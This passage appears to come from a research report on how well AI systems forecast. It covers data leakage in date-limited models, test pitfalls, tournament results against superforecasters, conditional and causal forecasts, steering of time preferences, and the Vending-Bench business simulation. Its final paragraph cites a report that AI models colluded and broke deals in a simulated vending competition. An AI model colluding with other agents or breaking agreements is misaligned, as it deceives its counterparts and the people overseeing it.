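One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, and its written reasoning mentioned ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that came after the cutoff date it was supposed to follow. Violations are seldom this obvious. The models trained for reasoning kept to the cutoff in 98.8% of their written explanations, yet they had a larger advantage on the first group than the other models did. Reading a model's explanation is therefore an unreliable way to find leaks.

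Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on the two groups of questions, with early Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the second group was not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably included the answers, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so leakage is the most likely explanation.

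Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, report that instructions stating the cutoff explicitly work better than those describing a historical scene, although models still use knowledge from after the cutoff. Li and colleagues tested only instructions, and methods that remove knowledge from the model itself might do better.

### Errors that a clean model does not prevent

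The people who write tests for a vintage model know what happened after its data stop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in tests that ask models to forecast events that have already happened, and several of these errors also apply to tests of vintage models.

When a test includes only questions that have been settled, a question's inclusion can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a test assembled in 2025 can include this question only because she had died. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way. They recommend using only questions for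 which every possible answer could have been checked by the date of the test.

Questions written from news reports can also be ones that nobody would have asked in advance. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Questions written from history books to test a vintage model would have a similar problem, because the books describe crises that led to wars in more detail than crises that did not.

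Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The ranking reflects what people later found important. A vintage model connected to such a search engine would lose much of its protection against such leaks.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may also match human forecasters by copying their forecasts from its training data. Talkie's training text also contains predictions by economists, generals and journalists of the 1920s. A correct answer could repeat one of these predictions, which would still be useful but would not show that the model can foresee more than its sources did.

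Many outcomes also depend on the same few events. Suppose a test has 100 questions about 1950, and every answer depends on whether there was a world war in the 1940s. A forecaster that considers war and peace equally likely answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that answers as if war were certain scores 0 if there is a war and 1 if there is not. If both outcomes were equally likely, the second forecaster's expected score would be 0.5, twice as bad, but it would still have a 50% chance of beating the first. Adding questions doesn't help, because the 1940s happened only once. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different starting dates, which a family of models with different cutoffs makes possible.

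The Brier score, on which lower is better, may also be a poor measure of foresight about rare events. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but always forecasts 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. One that always forecasts 5% on the rare events but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, scoring about 0.1. If the most important long-run consequences are rare, a model could be much better at foreseeing them and still rank lower.

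Past events are also hard to use as training for long-range forecasting. If developers train a model on events in random order, later events reveal the answers to questions about earlier ones. Training on events in chronological order prevents this, but the model has then already been trained on what happened just before each question, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts. To train for forecasts twenty years ahead, the model would have to learn from its errors without retaining information about the events, which Paleka and colleagues describe as an open problem.

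### Predicting changes in values

Training data also record what people approved of at the time. A model that learns from today's ratings learns today's moral views, including any that later generations will reject. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that chatbots could reinforce such views in their users and slow moral change. They used historical text to test whether a model can follow or anticipate moral change.

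Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to further train 18 models, one small and one large for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its century. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and world views.

A separate AI model then moves through the centuries, learning at each step from the preferences of that century's stand-in. In the first task, its score depends on how closely its values match the current century's. In the second, matches with later centuries count for more, so anticipating change should raise its score. In the third, the stand-ins also learn from the separate model's output, imitating how chatbots influence their users.

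Some of the methods retrained the model on the latest preferences. Others extrapolated from changes between earlier centuries. For example, if support for a practice had fallen from 60% to 50% over a century, a straight-line extrapolation would put it at 40% a century later. The table gives the scores on the second task, where higher is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of preferences as RLHF but without a separate reward model.

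| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences, continuing from the previous model | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Latest preferences, starting afresh | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| One century ahead, continuing | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| One century ahead, starting afresh | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Two centuries ahead, continuing | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Two centuries ahead, starting afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

The best score came from following the latest preferences without trying to predict. Extrapolation helped in some RLHF runs, but those results were erratic, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to stability. In some runs on the third task, training damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers describe all the results as exploratory.

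The stand-ins are a larger problem. Qiu and colleagues made them by training Llama 3, a modern model, on old text, so even the thirteenth-century version started from a model already trained on text about the abolition of slavery. They acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the text is in English, and nine centuries provide only eight changes from one century to the next to learn from.

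Models trained only on old text would make better stand-ins for people of the past, and Luo and colleagues list studying past social values as one use of their model. They also warn that values from after the cutoff may have leaked into it. Such a leak would be harder to detect than a leaked fact, because it is much less clear which opinions nobody could have held in 1913 than who was president in 1936.

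Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their second and third tasks reward closeness to the views of later centuries, which treats those views as better. Cleaner data would not solve this problem. If a model trained on text up to 1880 had predicted that support for eugenics would grow over the next few decades, its forecast would have been accurate, but that would not have been a reason for it to recommend eugenics.

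## Forecasting tournaments and the length of the forecast

In a live forecasting tournament, entrants predict events that have not happened yet, so the outcome cannot be in a model's training text or in search results. This rules out leakage without the need to build a vintage model. However, the organisers have to wait for the outcomes, and so far the main tournaments with AI entrants have mostly scored forecasts less than a year ahead.

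Tests on past events are quicker, but Metaculus distrusts them after reviewing several claims that AI systems had matched the best human forecasters. One system scored slightly better than a human crowd on 177 past questions, but only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions.

### The Brier score

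Most of the results below use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If f is the probability a forecaster gives to an event and o is the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), the score is

(f − o)².

A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

The score rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score is

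p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when f equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 50% or 90% scores 0.25.

Forecasts of different lengths are hard to compare because even a perfect forecaster's Brier score depends on how predictable the event is. Suppose a minister has a 99% chance of still being in office next week and a 60% chance two years from now. A forecaster who knows both probabilities exactly will average about 0.01 on the first question and 0.24 on the second. The forecasts are equally good, but the later outcome is less predictable. To find out whether skill declines as forecasts get longer, researchers have to compare forecasters on the same questions or against a simple baseline.

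### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continuing tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Software generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or a crowd's estimate serves as a probability. The Institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks, and teams with AI systems have 24 hours to answer.

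In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier tournaments, answered a sample of 200 questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public's median forecast and 0.122 for the best AI system, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up with the superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

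The Institute tested whether each system's score was compatible with being as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which measures how easily two equally accurate forecasters could differ by the observed gap through chance, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude that two forecasters differ. A test with too few questions can easily miss a moderate difference, so a high value does not prove that they are equal. The Institute therefore says that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

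### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores still come from July 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. It also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method.

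The complaint about working alone is only partly right, because halfway through the nine-day exercise the participants could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, according to Karger and colleagues. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite objection, that it is unfair to compare a single model with a crowd's median, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

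A more serious problem is that the superforecaster baseline is old. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each question was. The Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. People also forecast better with AI help, so superforecasters might score better today. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

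### Whether the systems copy market prices

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may simply repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the price of each market question, and the Institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026) examined this in *The Copier Line* using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. ForecastBench scores such a forecast by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market's probability is 70%, the forecaster's is 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.09, the forecaster scores 0.04, and the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

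| Forecaster | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 0 |
| Copying the price shown, ten days older | +0.0076 |

Copying therefore cannot explain all of Cassi's score. Even a system that submitted the latest price would have done worse. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

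The objection has more force for most entrants. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Without the market price, the Institute's own baseline models scored little better than if they had answered 50% to every question. With the price, they did much better, but they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged.

With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found none that clearly beat the market. Without the correction, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, so part of its lead may be luck. The superforecasters'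 score is also uncertain because it is based on only 57 settled market questions.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters held the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The advantage on one question is small, since a 92% forecast has a squared error of 0.0064 and a 100% forecast has 0. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, the 100% forecast's error would have been 1. Only a long run of such decisions can show whether that much confidence was justified.

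### The Metaculus results

Metaculus runs separate competitions in which humans and AI systems forecast in the same season, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, according to the article. The scoring also rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can revise every forecast whenever news arrives.

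A stricter comparison sets a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bots trailed by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that either side was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

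When Good Judgment objected to the parity claim in July, it mentioned that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin. That is no longer true in the more recent seasons. Based on those seasons, the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters at forecasting a few months ahead, whatever the result of the new superforecaster round.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

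The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Metaculus says its spring 2026 tournament for bots had 297 scored questions, all about events between January and May of that year. ForecastBench nominally covers a longer period, since each dataset question asks for up to eight forecasts that differ only in their date, the last ten years away. The table shows when these forecasts fall due for the superforecasters' round and for Cassi's leading entry, which the company appears to have submitted on 10 May 2026, judging by its label.

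| Forecast horizon | Superforecasters | Cassi's leading entry |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

When the Institute announced likely parity in mid-July 2026, it could have scored the dataset forecasts from Cassi's entry only at 7 and 30 days, while the superforecasters' forecasts could already be scored at one year. The difficulty adjustment should make the two scores more comparable, but it cannot show how well Cassi's system forecasts a year ahead until that year has passed. Some forecasts from older AI systems can be scored at one year, but nobody can score a three-year forecast from ForecastBench before July 2027.

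ForecastBench's headline scores also combine horizons. The 2024 comparison pooled forecasts from 7 to 180 days ahead, so a system that was excellent at one week and poor at six months could have had the same average score as one that was moderately good at both.

The Hindustan Times article says that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but its only source for this is Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic. It adds that good AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. Riviere's opinion carries some weight because he works with such a system and his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion, but no scored comparison yet supports or contradicts it.

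Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to compete in an upcoming test with a slightly longer horizon, on roughly 35 questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts up to 210 turns ahead in a strategy game

In a simulated world, researchers can score long-range forecasts without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players played each game to turn 60. A language model then read a report on the state of the game and forecast what would happen between 30 and 210 turns later. For some questions it gave a probability, such as the chance that a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and for others it gave a range of values.

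On the yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The models made almost no mistakes about facts already in the report, so misreading the report does not explain the decline in accuracy.

The later scores are worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. Unpredictable events alone cannot explain this, because the unavoidable part of the score is p(1 − p), where p is the event's true chance, and this is at most 0.25. An average of 0.287 therefore implies that the squared distance between forecasts and true chances averaged at least 0.037, a typical error of 19 percentage points or more. All the questions came from only 11 games, so an unusual war in one or two of them could have affected many answers at once. Still, the models' long-range forecasts seem to have been overconfident.

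The models' forecasts of treasuries had a similar fault. Each model estimated an amount that a treasury would have only a 10% chance of falling below. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below the estimated amount.

For questions about amounts, the average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. Part of this increase probably comes from how Lee and colleagues scale the errors. They divide every treasury error by 2,000 gold, so a forecast that is 20% off counts for ten times as much when the treasury is ten times as large.

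The models that did best at 30 turns also tended to do well on ForecastBench, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was only 0.17 at 150 turns, although it rose to 0.48 at 210. A model's success at short real-world forecasts may therefore be an unreliable guide to how well it forecasts further ahead. The nine models were all from 2025 and were run without the elaborate procedures that companies like Cassi use, so newer systems may do better.

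Ten people tried 24 of the questions about amounts. Their combined forecast was no better than assigning equal probability to each of five ranges of values, so this small trial gives no sign that humans have an advantage in long-range forecasting either.

### What people have managed over years

In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and co-authors, described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen within 300 days from those that would not about as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of a forecast, at least within a year.

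The best-known evidence on longer-term forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. In a 2023 study, he and his co-authors scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage.

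The researchers chose subjects that change slowly. If 4% of borders change in 25 years, someone who gives every border a 4% chance scores about 0.04, which looks impressive but requires no knowledge of any particular country. The gap between specialists and others is therefore more informative than the low average error. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the study the only encouraging result in research on long-term forecasts, and notes that its forecasters were people, not AI systems.

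In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

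The tournament was meant to estimate risks over much longer periods, but its settled questions cover at most three years. Someone who forecast well up to 2025 may deserve more trust about 2100, but no one can yet check this. Superforecasters and experts made the same mistake about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that a long-range forecast is right.

The underestimates of AI continued after 2022. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open problems in mathematics) that year, and counts this as another failure. One explanation is that many questions about AI depend on the same overall rate of progress, so one wrong assumption about that rate can make the forecasts for all of them wrong. Another is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have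 happened before, which works badly when a trend is rapidly producing unprecedented events. If the second explanation is right, AI forecasters that have learned the same habit will make the same mistake. The mistake would matter more in long-range forecasts, because trends have more time to make the world unlike its past.

### Conditional forecasts

Foreseeing the consequences of an action also requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event, Y, assuming another, X, written P(Y | X). For example, the tutoring company might ask how likely a school's pupils are to pass algebra if the school adopts the company's assistant.

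According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them in about 2025. They seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. In November 2026, the Institute's researchers thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would improve gradually, and they were preparing a new test.

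An earlier result suggests the same conclusion. Half of ForecastBench's 2024 questions for AI systems asked about pairs of events, such as the chance that share prices reach a record and the economy enters a recession. Including these questions widened the superforecasters' lead in Brier score over the best AI system from 0.026 to 0.054. The superforecasters had not answered the combined questions, so Karger and colleagues estimated their answers by multiplying their forecasts for the two events as if the events were unrelated.

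The two abilities are linked, because P(Y | X) is the chance that both events happen divided by the chance of X. Suppose a recession has a 20% chance and a share-price record has a 50% chance. A forecaster who treats them as unrelated gives both together a 10% chance, which implies that a record is still 50% likely in a recession. If the true chance of both is 2%, the right conditional forecast is 10%, so the forecaster is badly wrong about it despite being right about the chance of each event.

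Real events are also an inefficient way to test conditional forecasts, because a forecast cannot be scored if its condition is not met. In that case, prediction markets have to return the money.

### Why a correct conditional forecast can give bad advice

Suppose there are 100 strong schools and 100 weak ones, and 80 of the strong schools and 20 of the weak ones adopt the tutoring assistant. The assistant lowers the algebra pass rate by 5 percentage points in every school that adopts it.

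| | Pass rate with the assistant | Pass rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong schools | 75% | 80% |
| Weak schools | 45% | 50% |
| All schools | 69% | 56% |

If a forecaster knows only whether a school adopts the assistant, the correct conditional forecasts are 69% for schools that adopt it and 56% for schools that don't. These forecasts would earn the best possible score, but a head teacher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the assistant raises results by 13 percentage points. Adoption predicts better results because strong schools adopt more often.

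The head teacher needs a causal forecast, the probability of an outcome if someone brings the condition about, written P(Y | do(X)). In this example, asking separately about strong and weak schools is enough, and both comparisons show the loss of 5 points. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this on a larger scale by making conditional forecasts for every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for a program. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome.

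FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* instead limits the kind of decision. The company says its system can produce causal forecasts when one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision will come soon and is hard to reverse. This is plausible, because a forecaster who already knows everything that could influence the choice learns nothing more about the school or its pupils from the choice. But full context is hard to obtain, and the claim that the method works comes from the company itself.

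### Replaying the same game

No one can directly check what would have happened to the same school without the assistant. In Freeciv, researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing in one copy and let both run. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one trial and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. They asked models for a forecast with and without news of the change, and scored both forecasts against the altered game.

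For all nine models, the news improved the forecasts on average in both trials. This is a modest test, because a forecast made without the news was bound to miss the effect of the change. A model could improve its forecast with only a rough idea that extra gold makes a civilisation richer, so the trials do not show that the models judged the size of the effect correctly.

In a further check, however, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, scored 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a condition that had no content. When the researchers told it about the switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. The information, and not merely the word "if", evidently caused the change.

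Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, with too few cases for firm conclusions. They also propose running each altered game many times. If an event happens in 70 of 100 runs, they can compare a forecast with 70%. With only one run, a forecaster who said 100% would usually score better than one who said 70%.

The Institute hopes to use such games to measure how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary to conditional forecasts, and from conditional to causal ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that these losses might be similar in the real world, even though real events are harder to forecast. That is uncertain, because the game's rules never change and its computer players follow fixed programs. A causal forecast about schools would also have to anticipate how pupils and teachers respond to the new product.

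## How finished language models choose and act over time

Forecasting tournaments measure how well a model predicts, but not whether it gives later consequences any weight when it chooses. Researchers have tested this mainly by offering finished models a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and by letting them run a simulated business for a long period.

### Fitting a discount curve to answers

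Psychologists measure people's patience with questions such as whether they would take $20 today or $55 in a week. Under the hyperbolic formula, in which an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, each question has one value of k that makes the two options equal:

k* = (A/S − 1)/D,

where S is the immediate amount. For this question, k* is 0.25. People with a lower k wait for the $55, and people with a higher one take the $20.

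Suppose someone gets three separate offers, each a choice between $50 today and a larger sum later: $60 in 100 days, $75 in 50 days or $100 in 20 days. The values of k* for these offers are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05. If they refuse the $60 but wait for the $75 and the $100, their k lies between 0.002 and 0.01. If they wait for the $60 but refuse the $100, no k fits all their answers. In that case, researchers take the value of k that fits the most answers and report the share of answers it fits as a measure of consistency.

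Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard set of 27 such questions. The last column of the table converts each k into the premium that would make a 100-day wait worthwhile.

| Who answered | k per day | Premium for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients (1999 study) | 0.025 | 250% |
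| Other people (1999 study) | 0.013 | 130% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 16% |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 16% |

The models look several times more patient than people, but their low discount rates (k) may reflect arithmetic and be weak evidence of concern for the future. Most of these offers pay far more than a savings account, so a model that only compared them with ordinary interest rates would nearly always wait.

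Measured patience also depended on the method. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead raised or lowered each later amount until the model changed its answer, the median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire's figure, and individual questions implied values as high as 0.657. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions, even with later amounts up to 20 times the immediate one. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that the $31 gave "immediate access to the money".

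### When a longer wait needs a smaller premium

A fitted k means little unless the model wants more money for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked this without assuming any particular discount curve. They varied the delay d and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later amount exceeds the sooner one, and fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r).

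The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half, so the model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero. Suppose b₀ = −1 and b₂ = 5, with r written as a fraction. If b₁ is −0.01 per day, the break-even premium is 26% for a 30-day wait and 40% for a 100-day wait, rising with the delay as it should for a discounter. If b₁ is +0.005 per day, the premium is 17% for 30 days but only 10% for 100.

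Qwen3-4B showed the second pattern, although it reasoned in writing before it answered. In gambles with stated odds, it almost always picked the option with the higher expected value, so the result isn't explained by a general inability to compare sums of money. The larger Qwen3-8B did require higher premiums for longer waits, but it hardly discounted over short delays. Two models from one family are too few to show that size caused the difference.

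### Time inside a language model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of such choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. They trained simple classifiers to use these activations to tell whether a text was about the short or the long term. The best classifier, which used layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

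Information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. To test for an effect, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into the processing of another and checked whether the answer changed. For example, they copied activations from a prompt with an eight-month deadline into one with no deadline. The part of layer 24 that moves information between words had one of the largest effects. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the model. This region is broad, and its layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is.

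These layers represent deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, this ordering changes into two separate groups, one for short-term choices and one for long-term ones.

The model's choices were much less orderly. In one task, it chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and the prompt set a deadline for the money to arrive. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose it in just half of the cases. It mostly picked whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly every time, but the Claude models seem to have used a crude rule of choosing the early payment for every deadline under ten years and the late one at ten.

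### Changing the choice from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the model's choices by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. They derived the numbers from the difference between short-term and long-term text. At layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise an even chance to 77%. Steering worked poorly at layer 26, where the classifier had been best at distinguishing short-term from long-term. Stronger steering also made the model's writing worse. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

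A follow-up with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, found stronger effects. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) derived their steering direction from pairs of answers such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay ranging from an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, before the model recommended waiting. The strongest long-term steering reduced this to 1.12, and the strongest short-term steering raised it to 8.34. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

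The training pairs contained no offers of money, so the direction evidently captures something that different kinds of choice share, though it is less clear what. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, so the steering may partly change the style of the advice. Mráz and Shenk didn't compare steering with simply telling the model to think long-term.

The same steering also affected how well the model planned trips lasting several days, with transport, meals and a budget. Moderate long-term steering raised the share of commonsense checks that its plans passed, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering lowered it. This is some evidence that choice and competence are linked. But almost none of the plans met every requirement, with or without steering, and planning a trip doesn't involve predicting effects years away.

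### Preference or echo

A person's preference for $100 next month over $50 today shouldn't depend on which option comes first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice, with no deadline, between $20,000 and a larger, later sum, and presented the options in both orders. The table shows how often five of the models chose the larger, later sum.

| Model | Later sum listed second | Later sum listed first |
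|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, so averaging the two orders would make it look moderately patient. The other three models in the upper part of the table consistently leaned towards the later sum. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 lost this consistency when the prompt included a deadline of one to five years, so a model may be consistent in one version of a task and not in another.

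The language of the question can matter too. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's answers in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly with those in languages that mark it weakly. The estimated discount rate was 1.948 to 2.210 in the first group and 1.715 to 1.948 in the second. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it's doubtful that a discount rate describes its choices at all, because it compared dates before amounts.

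Some answers seem to reflect human writing on a subject. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and to reason first. In the 1999 study, real patients discounted more steeply than other people, but the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often citing recovery and self-control. It once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Its answers apparently drew on what people write about recovery from addiction.

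A model's explanation of a choice isn't enough to establish why it made that choice. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had imitated the way many people answer such questions. That may be true, but a model's explanation can be unrelated to its answer. In their test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days. The model wrote almost the same argument for taking the $47 when the later sum was $924 and when it was $925, but it chose the $47 in the first case and the $925 in the second.

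The distinction between having a preference and echoing human text may also be too sharp. A model could learn a pattern from human text and still apply it consistently, and the pattern would then predict its behaviour as well as a preference would. This is plausible for Qwen3-32B given the steering results, but the effects of order and role-play make it implausible for several other models. Many of these questions also ask for advice about a user's money, so the answers may reflect what the model treats as good advice for people rather than how it would weigh delayed results in its own tasks.

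### Running a business for a simulated year

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built a test in which models must act on their own for much longer. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the original version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

The current version lasts a simulated year and is closer to real trade. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so it would run out of money after 250 days if it did nothing. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Sales vary with the season, weather and day of the week.

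A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100 million tokens of text. It can process only about 69,000 tokens at a time, and older messages drop out automatically. If it agrees on a delivery date in March and doesn't write it down, it may no longer have access to the date by April. The model has tools for notes and reminders, and the test partly measures how well it uses them.

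The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The newest result comes from a version in which several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because competition lowers profits.

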